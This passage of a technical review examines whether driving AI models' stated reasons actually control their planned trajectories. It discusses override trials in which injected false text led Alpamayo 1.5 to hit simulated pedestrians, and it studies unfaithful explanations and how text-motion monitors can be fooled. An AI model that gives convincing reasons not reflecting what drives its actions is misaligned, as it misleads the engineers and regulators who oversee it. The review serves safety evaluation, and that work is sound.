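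The most striking result in the KAIST study concerns direction. The researchers took unedited outputs in which the text called for a move to the left or right and checked on which side the trajectory ended:

| Model and footage | Path ended on the stated side | Median gap between "left" and "right" paths |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 (93%) | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA | 66 of 74 (89%) | not given |
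| Alpamayo 1, NVIDIA | 59 of 121 (49%) | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA | 71 of 155 (46%) | 0.01 m |

Taken literally, Alpamayo's stated direction predicts the car's actual direction no better than chance. But this measure works much better for turns at junctions than for nudges around parked trucks.

Alpamayo's trajectory covers 6.4 seconds, or 64 metres at 10 m/s. On a curved road, a car that stays in its lane ends up about s² / 2R to the side of the line it was first pointing along, where s is the distance travelled and R is the radius of the curve. With a radius of 2,000 metres, which most drivers would call a straight road, the car ends up about 1 metre to the side. That is enough to cancel a one-metre nudge in the other direction. With a radius of 500 metres, the distance is about 4 metres.

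The car's starting angle also matters, because pointing one degree away from the direction of the lane moves the end of a 64-metre path by 1.1 metres. A car that nudges left to pass a truck may be back in the middle of its lane within six seconds, so the end of the path would not show the nudge.

If the text has nothing to do with the path, about half of the paths will end on the stated side. The result will be the same if the car makes every nudge its text describes but curves, starting angles and returns to the lane decide where most paths end. With 155 cases, 46 percent is well within the range that chance would produce, so the test can't separate the two explanations.

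Curves in the road don't fully explain the model's score. Some of the 155 roads must have been straight enough for a lasting nudge to show, so a model that always did what its text stated should have scored at least somewhat above half. But a fair test would measure the largest sideways movement from the centre of the lane. Another option is to change "left" to "right" in the text, keep the same random numbers and check whether the path moves right. The Mistake edit already makes such changes, so the researchers would only have to record the direction of the shift as well as its size.

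The endpoint is a fairer measure for AutoVLA, because with a median gap of 7 metres, many of its "left" and "right" paths must have been real turns. But AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, and an instruction to turn left could produce both the text and the turn. The edits suggest something like this, since changing the meaning of AutoVLA's text had little effect on its path.

### Do the two studies of Alpamayo 1.5 really disagree?

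The effects described as "strongly causal" and "weakly coupled" are fairly close in size once they are put on the same scale, although the two phrases sound like opposite findings about the same model.

Nguyen and colleagues' false pedestrian and Manalu and colleagues' strongest edit changed the planned trajectory by roughly similar amounts, within a factor of two of each other. The false pedestrian shortened the plan by 0.35 metres after two seconds, equivalent to constant extra braking of about 0.17 m/s². If that braking continued through the whole 6.4-second plan, the two trajectories would be about 1.2 metres apart on average and 3.5 metres apart at their endpoints. Manalu and colleagues found an average of 0.64 metres and an endpoint shift of 2.1 metres. The comparison is only rough because the planned braking may not have been constant.

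The simulator could account for the rest. Its images were unfamiliar to the model, and Nguyen and colleagues used empty roads, where nothing in the images strongly favored a particular speed. In NVIDIA's recordings, a car ahead or a red light would often have kept the plan from changing.

The conclusions differ mainly because the studies compared the effect with different things. Nguyen and colleagues compared it with its own variation and found it consistent, while Manalu and colleagues compared it with the effect of losing all the cameras and found it small. A change in the plan can be both consistent and small. A shift of half a metre in a single plan may not matter, but it can put the car 20 metres behind in six seconds if the false text persists.

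The wording of the new text also matters. With Alpamayo 1, the Mistake edit moved the plan almost five times as far as the Negate edit, although both contradicted the original decision. A language model wrote the Mistake sentences to follow the original closely, while Negate used a template that may have sounded less like the model's own text. Nguyen and colleagues wrote their sentences to match Alpamayo's style. An experiment may therefore find no effect because of how its sentence was worded. This is another reason to be cautious about the single scene in *CausalDriveBench* where new text had no effect on Alpamayo 1.5.

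Alpamayo version 1.5 seems to respond to meaning more reliably than version 1, but how much more also depends on the choice of edit. In the simulator, the false reasons to brake had six to eight times as much effect on version 1.5 as on version 1. On real footage, Negate had about six times as much effect on version 1.5, but Mistake had only 1.3 times as much.

Song and colleagues' models read their speed and past positions as text and wrote their trajectories as text, which may have made copying especially easy. They also planned only three seconds ahead. The decoupling hypothesis may well describe these models, but it is too broad if it also covers Alpamayo 1.5, whose plans changed in the right direction when only the meaning of the text changed.

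### Agreement is not influence

On one point the results from all three groups fit together. How well the text matches the driving is a poor guide to whether the text influenced it:

| Model | Does the text match the driving? | Does changing its meaning change the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| ORION | Usually | Hardly, or in the wrong direction |
| AutoVLA | Usually, for left and right | A little |
| Alpamayo 1 | Often not | Sometimes |
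| Alpamayo 1.5 | Often not | Yes, by a modest amount |

Of the four models, the two whose text best fits their driving respond least to that text's meaning. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and the measures of agreement for Alpamayo have the problems described above. But ORION shows that a model can explain its driving convincingly at nearly every step with text whose meaning its planner doesn't use.

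In every study, something besides the text also influenced the driving. Song and colleagues' models followed their priors when these conflicted with the reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 stopped for a car that filled its lane even when its text described a clear road. In Manalu and colleagues' tests, blanking the cameras moved every model's plan much farther than any edit to the text did.

These results may not hold for the next version of a model. Deleting the reasoning text moved Alpamayo 1's plans 22 centimetres more than rewording it did, but for its successor the difference was half a centimetre.

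## Can training make the driving follow the stated reason, and should it?

Alpamayo 1.5 responds to the meaning of its text more than Alpamayo 1 does, so the link between text and driving can change from one version of a model to the next. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, although the two versions also differ in other ways. Several groups have tried to strengthen the link, but most of their methods tie the trajectory more firmly to the manoeuvre in the text ("slow down") than to the reason for it ("for the pedestrian").

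### Rewarding agreement

The simplest method is to reward a model when what it says matches how it drives. *WorkDrive* (2026), on driving through roadworks, does this with reinforcement learning. For each scene, the model generates four outputs, each with a declared manoeuvre and a trajectory. Software calculates each trajectory's direction from its average curvature and compares that direction with the declared manoeuvre. The reward is a score for correct formatting multiplied by a score for agreement, and training favours outputs that score above the average of the four.

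In *DriveMA* (2026), the model generates a short manoeuvre label and then the waypoints, which can depend on both the label and the other inputs. Software can check a label from a fixed list more reliably than a free-form sentence. NVIDIA's agreement reward for Alpamayo works on the same principle.

Training that rewards agreement between the text and the trajectory can change either one to match the other. Suppose a model's planner uses only the images, and it brakes for the pedestrian in 80 percent of outputs and keeps speed in the rest, whatever the text. Half the texts are "slow down" and half are "keep speed." "Slow down" matches the plan 80 percent of the time and "keep speed" 20 percent, so overall agreement is 50 percent. Training makes "slow down" more common because it earns more reward. Once the model always generates it, agreement reaches 80 percent, even though the text still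 has no effect on the plan.

The same reward could also teach the planner to follow the text, because among the outputs with "keep speed", those in which the car does keep its speed score higher. But the planner can learn this only while both texts still occur. As "keep speed" disappears from the outputs, the planner loses the examples that would teach it to respond to that text.

To find out whether the reward made the plan follow the text or only changed the text, an engineer can overwrite the manoeuvre in the trained model's text, keep the images and random numbers the same, and count how often the plan follows the new words. The engineer then repeats the test on the model from before it was trained with the reward. If agreement between text and plan rose but this count didn't, the model has only become better at generating text that fits its plan. Foutter and colleagues describe this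 kind of test but consider it generally impractical to train on directly.

### A different trajectory for every decision

Zhang, Shum and Breckon (2026) explain in *Commit2Drive* that a planner can ignore its own text because each recorded scene normally comes with one decision and one trajectory. If the driver slowed down, the planner can learn from the images alone to slow down in such scenes, without using the text.

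Their remedy is to train on several decisions for the same scene:

1. Software reads the expert driver's decision from the next three seconds of motion. It is one of four (stop, slow, keep speed or accelerate), with a target such as the speed to reach.
2. For each other decision, the software keeps the driver's path but changes the timing, which gives a new trajectory.
3. It discards trajectories that would cause a collision and decisions that would break a traffic rule.
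4. The planner trains on all the remaining pairs of decision and trajectory.

In the pedestrian scene, the same images would now come with two trajectories, one that stops before the crossing and one that only slows, so the planner has to use the decision to tell which to produce.

In closed-loop tests on Bench2Drive, the stated decision and the trajectory of Zhang and colleagues' model disagreed in 1.8 percent of frames. In MindDrive, the earlier model whose design they adapted, the two disagreed in the vast majority of frames. The new model's driving score of 78.50 and success rate of 55.91 percent were slightly above ORION's, so the tighter link between decision and trajectory doesn't seem to have made the simulated driving worse.

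The 1.8 percent is still an agreement score. Different decisions led to clearly different trajectories, whereas MindDrive's led to nearly the same one, and this is better evidence that the words control the motion. But the link covers only the decision about speed. If the text is "slow down for the pedestrian", the training makes the car slow down, but it doesn't show that the pedestrian was the reason for the decision.

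### Pinocchio's five checks

Foutter and colleagues also try to cover the stated reason. Their critic, Pinocchio, scores the five links described earlier, from the image through the description, justification and manoeuvre to the trajectory.

The training set contained 40,000 examples in four equal groups: existing annotations, the planner's own outputs, records with one part swapped in from another scene, and records in which a language model planted a contradiction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link consistent or inconsistent, and a smaller vision-language model learned to predict those labels.

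Four people also labelled 100 of the records. Leaving out ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the link. Agreement corrected for chance (kappa) was lowest, at 0.52, for whether the justification fits the scene, and highest, at 0.83, for whether the manoeuvre fits the justification. People also found it hard to judge whether the justification fits the scene. The published prompt may add some confusion, because it tells Gemini to compare the justification with the camera image, while the paper defines this check as a comparison with the written description.

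During reinforcement learning, the planner's reward is:

reward = −ADE + (ln P₁ + ln P₂ + ln P₃ + ln P₄ + ln P₅) + format score

Each P is the critic's estimated probability that a link is consistent. If all five are 0.9, the middle term is −0.53. If one drops to 0.05, the term falls to −3.42. That drop equals the penalty for 2.9 metres of extra trajectory error, so a single contradiction can outweigh a much better path. The format score is 1 for a well-formed output and −10 otherwise.

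The planner trained on about 100,000 scenes from the United States. Foutter and colleagues then tested it on about 20,000 scenes from Germany, against versions with other rewards. One alternative had a general-purpose model score each output against a reference answer, much like NVIDIA's reasoning reward. The table gives ADE in metres and the share of outputs that passed each check:

| Measure | Fine-tuning only | Trajectory error as reward | Reference answer as reward | Pinocchio |
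|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 6.12 | 4.17 | 4.28 | 4.32 |
| Description fits image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Justification fits scene | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre fits justification | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Trajectory fits manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Trajectory fits justification | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| Overall | 27.7% | 43.4% | 57.5% | 61.4% |

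Pinocchio had the highest overall consistency, 61.4 percent, but its ADE was 15 centimetres higher than with training on trajectory error alone. Its advantage came from the two checks that involve the trajectory. It did worse than the reference-answer method at fitting the text to the scene, which is also where the critic is least accurate. On about 15,000 American scenes its lead was smaller, 64.8 percent against 62.4. Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases.

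Training on trajectory error alone raised consistency by almost 16 points, although that reward ignores the text. A planner that brakes more reliably for pedestrians will match the words "slowing for the pedestrian" more often, even if the words don't affect its braking. Similarly, in the preliminary study of 200 Alpamayo samples, trajectories often improved where the reasoning did not. Sideways errors fell most reliably when the explanation had also improved. But when the two models' explanations were of similar quality, errors along the road fell about as often whether or not those explanations fitted the scene.

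Another alternative came closer to rewarding the text's influence on the trajectory. It rewarded the model for giving its trajectory a higher probability with its own text than with five texts that called for other manoeuvres. Overall consistency was 43.9 percent, hardly better than with a reward based on trajectory error alone. The five checks measure whether the text fits the trajectory rather than whether it influences it, so this reward could have made the planner depend more on its text without raising the score. Overwriting the text in the trained planners would have shown whether they depended on it more.

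### Sixty-six edited scenes

Foutter and colleagues expected faithful reasoning to help most in rare situations. They took 66 of the German scenes and had Gemini add a hazard to the front camera image, such as a fire on the road, an oncoming vehicle in the wrong lane or a fallen cyclist. Gemini then judged whether the text and the plan responded properly. If each scene counts once, the published percentages correspond to these numbers of scenes:

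| Planner | Text responds | Plan responds | Both fit the hazard and each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 | 21 | 5 |
| Trajectory error as reward | 11 | 16 | 3 |
| Reference answer as reward | 6 | 14 | 3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 | 10 | 3 |

The paper's main result for this test is that Pinocchio made the planner 1.6 times as responsive as Alpamayo 1.5 (7.6 percent against 4.6). The difference is only five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The larger gap in the plans, 21 scenes against 10, is more promising. But Alpamayo was built for video from several cameras, so adding a hazard to a single front image may have put it at a disadvantage.

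Even the best planner failed in 61 of the 66 scenes. None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, and Foutter and colleagues treat the results as indicating a trend rather than measuring driving skill. They also scored the plans without carrying them out, so the test can't show whether any of the hazards would have led to a crash.

### Revising a manoeuvre before driving it

Instead of scoring the text from outside, Peng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual VLA*, have the model criticise its own proposal. The work comes mainly from NVIDIA, and the model resembles Alpamayo-R1. It plans in four steps:

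1. It proposes manoeuvres for the next 6.4 seconds, such as "keep speed" followed by "decelerate".
2. It either goes straight to the trajectory or generates a paragraph about what would happen if it followed the proposal.
3. If it generated the paragraph, it revises the manoeuvres.
4. It produces a trajectory from the final manoeuvres.

In the pedestrian scene, the model might first propose keeping its speed, then generate text about reaching the crossing while the pedestrian is still on it, and then change the proposal to slowing down. The "imagining" is done in words, without a simulator.

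To create training examples, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model twice on each scene, once with its own manoeuvres and once with the human driver's filled in. They kept the scenes where the human's manoeuvres led to a better trajectory. A larger model then explained why the earlier model's manoeuvres were worse than the human's. As with other automatic labels, the larger model already had the preferred answer when it wrote the reason.

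The table shows the ADE in metres for models without route information. Each model produced six plans per scene:

| Version | Best of six plans | Average of six plans |
|---|---|---|
| States manoeuvres, never revises | 0.841 | 1.622 |
| Same, with the human's manoeuvres filled in | 0.483 | 0.997 |
| Retrained on the hard scenes, without the reasoning text | 0.791 | 1.504 |
| Counterfactual VLA, chooses when to revise | 0.765 | 1.561 |
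| Counterfactual VLA, revision switched off | 0.790 | 1.489 |
| Counterfactual VLA, forced to revise every time | 0.932 | 2.114 |

Filling in the human driver's manoeuvres nearly halved the error. Since this changed the text but not the trained model, it shows that the stated manoeuvre strongly affects the trajectory. The test used only correct manoeuvres, so it doesn't show whether the model would follow a dangerous one.

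The evidence for the critical paragraph is much weaker. The best plan's error fell from 0.841 to 0.765, but retraining the model on the same hard scenes without the reasoning produced about two thirds of that improvement. Counterfactual VLA's average plan was slightly better with revision switched off. A second round of training lowered its average error to 1.503, the same as the version retrained without reasoning.

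When the model could choose whether to revise its proposal, it did so in about 15 percent of outputs. Forcing it to revise every time made the driving worse because the model often replaced good manoeuvres with bad ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that a model should reason selectively. On easy roads, self-criticism made this model's plans less accurate, even though a passenger could take it as a sign of care.

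Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, question whether imagined outcomes improve a model's grasp of causes. They trained five vision-language models on accident videos, with and without a step about whether the accident would have happened without its cause. All five became better at recognising when to stop and worse at recognising when to keep going. The model with the largest gain, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, rose from 22 to 46 percent correct in scenes that called for a stop but fell from 59 to 45 percent in scenes that called for keeping speed.

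The researchers also hid objects in the videos. Hiding the cause of an accident changed the models' decisions about as often as hiding something irrelevant, whereas people changed their decisions only when the cause disappeared. The extra text seemed to influence the decisions, mainly by making them more cautious. These tests used accident videos and simple decisions, so they don't refute Peng and colleagues' results. But they show that text can come to influence a model's decisions more without identifying the cause any better.

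### Reasons from a rule-based planner

Another approach is to train on better reasons. Most training texts are observers' guesses about why a human acted. *Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead takes its reasons from rule-based planners, hand-written programs whose steps an engineer can record.

They ran three such planners in simulation and saved what each one computed while choosing a trajectory. Software turned this record into text with four parts: the scene, the rule or safety limit in force, the options considered and the decision. A simplified example is "car ahead at 12 metres; desired gap 20 metres; keeping speed rejected; slow down". A vision-language model with 4 billion parameters then learned to take camera images and generate first this text, then the planner's trajectory.

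With three cameras, the average displacement error (ADE) at three seconds fell from 0.47 metres without reasoning to 0.28 with a short explanation and 0.26 with a detailed one. The share of plans that missed the target by too much fell from 8.3 to 6.4 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from stating the active rule and the chosen manoeuvre, and the extra detail added little.

The training reasons are true of the program that produced the trajectory, which makes them better than guesses about a human driver's reasons, but the new model may not plan for the same reasons. It could generate "desired gap 20 metres" and still plan its braking from the brake lights in the image. Gao and colleagues describe the reasoning as tied to the motion "by construction". That holds for the program and its training examples but needs testing in the model that learned from them. The reported results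 compare separately trained models, and none of them test whether changing a trained model's text changes its planned motion. All the tests were open-loop and used simulated scenes.

### The danger of obeying the text

If these methods make the text govern the car's motion, a false sentence can cause a crash. In the override trials, Alpamayo 1.5 hit simulated pedestrians after researchers wrote that the road was clear. Text with no influence on the driving avoids this danger, but it may explain little about the driving even when it is true.

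The model can also create this danger without outside interference. In the same simulator, the Alpamayo models' text sometimes omitted a pedestrian standing in their lane. A planner that relied only on the text would have had no basis for braking. Yet Alpamayo 1.5 stopped in every override trial where researchers left its text unchanged. Its access to the images probably helped, because a planner can use them to detect a pedestrian the text omits. But that access also makes the text a less reliable guide to why the car braked.

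A reasonable aim is to let a small part of the text control the car's motion and to limit what that part can do. Making the car follow free text completely would be a poor goal while models make this many errors.

### Limits and independent checks

Zhang and colleagues restrict the decision before it reaches the planner, using sentences from the model's own object detectors to determine which decisions are allowed. When the car is near the stop line at a red light, the model can't choose to keep its speed or accelerate. A rule-based program can also supply the decision, and the same planner carries it out without retraining.

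The 1.8 percent mismatch rate suggests that such a planner can follow a limited decision closely. The protection depends on the detectors, though. If they miss the pedestrian, "accelerate" stays on the list. Also, nothing forces the planner to follow the decision when the car is driving, because the link between the two comes only from training.

*XCoT-VLA* (2026), from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, replaces sentences with two to six special tokens that feed into the trajectory. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026) removes free text from the decision. A logic program chooses the manoeuvre by fixed rules, and a neural network works out the trajectory. Engineers could trace the choice through the rules, but the choice would still be wrong if the program received incorrect information about the road.

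Another safeguard is a separate monitor that runs while the car drives. Zhang and colleagues mention existing monitors that flag or reject mismatches between text and motion. Such a monitor would catch a car that speeds up after outputting "slow down", but it would pass the most dangerous output in the override trials, "the road is clear, accelerate" followed by acceleration, because the words and the motion agree.

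Catching that error requires comparing the text with the road. Pinocchio does this, but its balanced accuracy was 81 percent when judging whether the description fits the image, compared with 88 percent when judging whether the trajectory fits the manoeuvre. If it were equally accurate on correct and incorrect descriptions, it would reject about one correct description in five, which is too often for a car to brake each time. A detector that shares no cameras or software with the driving model would also be less likely to miss a pedestrian the model had missed.

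### An accurate report instead

Developers could also stop trying to make the text control the motion and instead train the model to report accurately what did control it. A false report could still mislead an engineer, but it couldn't affect the driving. With this goal, it is no longer a problem if an agreement reward changes the text to fit the trajectory.

However, a stated reason can match the manoeuvre without being its cause, because several different reasons can fit the same braking. To train a model to report causes, developers could reward it for naming an object only if erasing that object from the images changes the plan. None of the training methods described here uses such a reward.

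There is little evidence that current models give accurate reports. Manalu and colleagues found that the direction a model states in its text does not reliably predict the direction of its trajectory, although curves in the road may explain part of that result. Even a model trained to name the objects that change its plan would need retesting with each new version, because a report that does not affect the driving can become inaccurate without any visible change in how the car drives.

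## Can a stated reason count as evidence in a safety case?

A company that wants to run driverless cars has to show that they are safe enough, which it does with a safety case. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The top claim might be that the car can carry passengers around one city in daylight. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with concrete evidence, such as a test result.

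Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, built a case of this kind for SimLingo, a VLA that drives in the CARLA simulator. They listed SimLingo's functions and how each could fail, considered the effects in nine situations, such as changing lanes or reversing, and rated how severe, likely and controllable each hazard was. Commentary on the driving is one of five functions the system must provide, alongside others such as reaching the destination and rejecting dangerous instructions. To use that commentary as evidence that the car drives safely, the developer must also show what the text reveals about the driving.

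### What the standards cover

Four documents shape most of these arguments. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a failed chip or a programming error. The current edition dates from 2018. A draft replacement for its part on software, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6*, has gone to ISO's members for comment.

A driving model can also fail when nothing is broken. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) covers hazards that arise because the specification was incomplete or the system doesn't perform well enough. ISO had a working draft of the second edition in July 2026.

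*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI components in production vehicles. It describes properties of AI systems that developers can use to build a safety claim, but it doesn't cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026.

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL 4600, 2023) sets out how to build and evaluate a safety case, the whole argument that a vehicle driving without human supervision is safe. Phil Koopman, its lead technical contributor, said in *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that it standardizes the safety case rather than the product.

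| Standard | Current edition | A problem it would cover at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | A memory error deletes the pedestrian from the car's records |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Every part works, but the car doesn't recognise her in fog |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | The network makes mistakes because few training images showed pedestrians at night |
| UL 4600 | 2023 (third edition) | The safety argument overlooks people who step out from behind a van |

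A false stated reason will usually be a matter for ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, since a network that generates one may be working exactly as its developers built it. Neither document mentions generated explanations in its published summary. A developer may offer them as evidence, but how faithful they have to be depends on what the developer uses them for:

| Use | What has to be true of the text | Does the evidence show this? |
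|---|---|---|
| Finding failures in logs | Odd text is more common when something has gone wrong | Yes, well enough for a search |
| Labelling data | The text is right about the road, with a known error rate | Only after checks against other labels |
| Suggesting tests | The text sometimes names a real influence on the plan | Yes |
| Warning while the car drives | The text changes when the plan becomes unsafe, and rarely otherwise | Not with few enough false alarms |
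| Showing that the car acts for the right reasons | The factor in the text made the difference to the plan | No |

### Logs, labels and test ideas

An engineer with a million recorded plans can't watch all the video, but she can search the text for "speed bump" on streets that have none. In Nguyen and colleagues' simulator runs, this search would have found the place where Alpamayo 1.5 got stuck. The search is useful even if the text didn't cause the failure, and a harmless match takes only a few minutes to check. But the number of matches can't be used as a failure rate, because the search misses every failure with ordinary-looking text, and some models generate no text in routine traffic.

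Text used for labelling has to describe the road correctly, but it doesn't have to reflect what influenced the labelling model's own trajectory. Errors in labels can still distort a safety case. Suppose a model labels 800 of 1,000 real pedestrian crossings and misses 200, mostly at night. If the car under test fails at 2 of the labelled crossings and 8 of the missed ones, its failure rate appears to be 0.25 percent when it is really 1 percent. Topan, Anand and colleagues make the general point in *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework* that developers must measure the precision and recall of their labels and allow for them in the safety argument.

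Stated reasons are probably most useful for suggesting tests. If the text is "slowing for the pedestrian", testers can remove the pedestrian from the input and see whether the car still slows. At worst, a false reason wastes one test, and the result may point to the real cause, as it did when Motional's researchers removed the traffic cone. But testing only what the text mentions can miss the real cause. A model that brakes because its speed was already falling is unlikely to generate that as its reason, so testers also need a list of possible causes that doesn't come from the model.

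### What happens to the text when the cameras degrade?

A run-time warning has to work while the car is moving, without an engineer to check it. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), both of NVIDIA, tested whether changes in the stated reason could serve as such a warning. They used Alpamayo R1, the 10-billion-parameter model also called Alpamayo 1.

They took 1,996 recorded scenarios and damaged the images in eight ways: four strengths of random noise, darkening, brightening, light fog and heavy fog. In about 18,000 trials, they compared the model's output on each damaged version with its output on the clean one. The text changed in about a third of the comparisons. In one example, the model first kept its distance from the vehicle ahead, then described a road where "no critical agent needs attention".

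When the text changed, the trajectory deviated by 21.8 metres on average, compared with 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These figures don't mean that the car would have ended up 21.8 metres off course. The deviation is a norm over the whole trajectory:

deviation = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₄²)

Here d₁ to d₆₄ are the distances between matching waypoints. If every waypoint moved by the same distance d, the deviation would be 8d, so 21.8 metres corresponds to about 2.7 metres at each waypoint and 4.1 metres to about half a metre.

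Priyadershi and Frtunikj counted a plan as unsafe if it deviated by more than 5 metres, which they describe as enough to cross several lanes at motorway speed. By their own formula, a sideways drift that grows steadily to 1.1 metres at the end of the plan would reach that threshold. The damaged images also made the plans only slightly worse on average. With the heaviest noise, the average displacement error from the human driver's path rose from 2.00 metres to 2.30. In dark images, 52 percent of plans counted as unsafe, but the average displacement error rose by 5 centimetres. Many of the "unsafe" plans must have differed from the original without being much worse.

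A change in the text worked fairly well as an alarm for these large deviations. It caught 65 percent of them and gave a false alarm in 10 percent of the other cases. With the lightest image noise, it caught 79 percent, with 4 percent false alarms. It was least reliable with the heaviest noise, where it caught 63 percent and the false alarms rose to 27 percent.

### A warning sign doesn't have to be a cause

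Fog can explain the whole pattern even if the text has no influence on the motion. If fog hides the car ahead, the language model may stop mentioning it, and the action expert, which also gets information from the images, may stop braking for it. The text would then be a useful sign of trouble even if the trajectory never depended on it. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the link "correlational rather than causal" for this reason. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how often each kind of damage changed the text and how far it moved the plan. The explanation is the same, since heavier damage affects both.

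The way the experiment handled random numbers may have exaggerated the link between the text and the plan. The researchers reset one random seed before every run, but generating text uses up random numbers. If the software draws the trajectory's starting noise from the same sequence, a change in the text's length gives the action expert different noise, which can change the plan by itself. The paper describes no separate seed for the trajectory. Repeating the comparison with that noise held fixed would show how much of the gap between 4.1 and 21.8 metres remains.

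In another experiment, the researchers stopped the same model after a single token, so that it planned without giving a reason, and the average error rose from 2.06 to 2.33 metres. This suggests that generating the text helps this model to plan. But the researchers acknowledge that they also changed how many tokens the model could generate, and that stronger evidence of a cause would need further controls. The result also doesn't show that the meaning of the text matters.

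A car on the road has no clean copy of a foggy image to compare with. Priyadershi and Frtunikj suggest, as future work, comparing the texts from one moment to the next or training a small classifier to recognise suspicious ones. The first method would have to tolerate harmless changes in the text, which occur because the scene changes and the model samples its words at random. It would also miss cases where only the trajectory changed, as in 38 of 265 cases in Mayumu and colleagues' blurring test. The confidence of the wording doesn't help either, because the model described the lane as clear just as confidently when the images were badly damaged.

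### Why most alarms would be false

When the text changed in this study, the plan had deviated by more than 5 metres in 83 percent of cases. That figure is high because large deviations were common, occurring in 18 to 71 percent of cases depending on the damage. Unsafe plans should be rare on an ordinary drive, so an alarm based on text changes would be wrong almost every time it went off.

Suppose that 1 plan in 10,000 is unsafe, and that an alarm catches 80 percent of unsafe plans and goes off for 5 percent of safe ones. With these invented rates, a million plans would give:

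| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe plans | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Only 80 of the 50,075 alarms are real, or about 1 in 626. If the car makes ten plans per second, an alarm would sound every two seconds on average. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.008 percent.

An alarm like this must not trigger hard braking, because that would put the car behind at risk. It could be more useful combined with another sign of danger. If a separate visibility sensor detects fog, and 1 plan in 100 is unsafe in such fog, 14 percent of the alarms would be correct. That might justify slowing down gently and saving the recording for an engineer.

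### Two outputs from one network

When a car's text is "the road is clear" and its plan is to keep going, the two can look like a pair of witnesses who agree. But both outputs depend on the same cameras and the same language model, so one mistake can produce both. The probability that both miss a pedestrian is:

P(both miss) = P(text misses) × P(plan misses, given that the text misses)

Suppose a driving model's explanation and its plan each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000. But if the plan misses 60 percent of the pedestrians that the explanation misses, both miss 60 in 10,000. A safety case that assumed independence would then understate the risk of both missing a pedestrian by a factor of 60.

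A separate rule-based checker is a better second source of evidence than the model's stated reason. In the pedestrian scene, a radar or laser sensor might measure her position as 30 metres ahead. The checker requires that the car always be able to stop before reaching her, assuming half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s². At 10 m/s, stopping takes 5 + 10² / (2 × 7) = 12.1 metres. A plan to keep driving at 10 m/s would break the rule after 1.8 seconds, so the checker would reject it whatever reason the model gave. It would accept the gentle stop at 2 m/s².

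An engineer can read this rule, test it separately and get the same answer each time. Mayumu and colleagues propose a similar approach that uses a formal set of distance rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, as the minimum and a smaller vision-language model to monitor the text.

*An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) contrasts explicit rules that limit a model's actions with training that makes the model more cautious. Trained caution can be useful, but it fails when the network fails. *VLM-CASE* (2026) reviews several ways of using vision-language models in driving, including EMMA and DriveGPT4, and finds that none has a safety guarantee built into its structure.

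The checker has its own weaknesses. If it gets the pedestrian's position from the same cameras as the driving model, fog can make both miss the pedestrian. Like modular cars, it also applies only the rules its designers thought of. And it can't support any claim about why the car braked, since it checks only whether the plan is acceptable.

### How NVIDIA's Halos treats explanations

NVIDIA presents Alpamayo's text as an explanation of the model's driving but doesn't appear to rely on that text for safety. Its safety system for autonomous vehicles is called Halos. In a product brief, NVIDIA (2025) shows an end-to-end model running beside a modular driving system. Safety guardrails check the end-to-end plan, and the controller receives either that plan or a fallback. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes pairing Alpamayo with "independent safety checks". According to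 NVIDIA, the Mercedes-Benz CLA has a similar design, in which a classical safety system runs in parallel to the AI.

In June 2026, NVIDIA called explainability and transparency "essential" for end-to-end models and mentioned Alpamayo's reasoning in the same passage. But it assigned the role of guardrail to deterministic, rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking.

The evidence that Topan and colleagues describe for a Halos safety case is mostly statistical. One of their example requirements is that the car should have no more than one serious traffic conflict of a certain kind in 20,000 hours at junctions. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a developer needs about three times as many hours without a failure. The factor of three comes from the chance of seeing no failures in N hours when the true rate is one in T hours:

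e^(−N/T) = 0.05, so N = T × ln 20 ≈ 3T

This requirement therefore takes 60,000 hours. Topan and colleagues give a target of no more than one death per 10 million to 100 million hours. A thousand cars driving day and night would need between 3 and 34 years to demonstrate that, so the framework adds simulation and, after release, data from customers' cars. The developer also has to measure how realistic the simulator is.

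None of the example requirements depends on what the car says about itself, but stated reasons could still help with one task in the framework, the human review of possible failures. The framework's software deliberately flags too many of these, because missing one is worse than a false alarm. Reviewers could use the stated reasons to decide which flagged events to look at first, as long as they didn't dismiss any event on that basis.

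### An argument from reasons, and what it lacks

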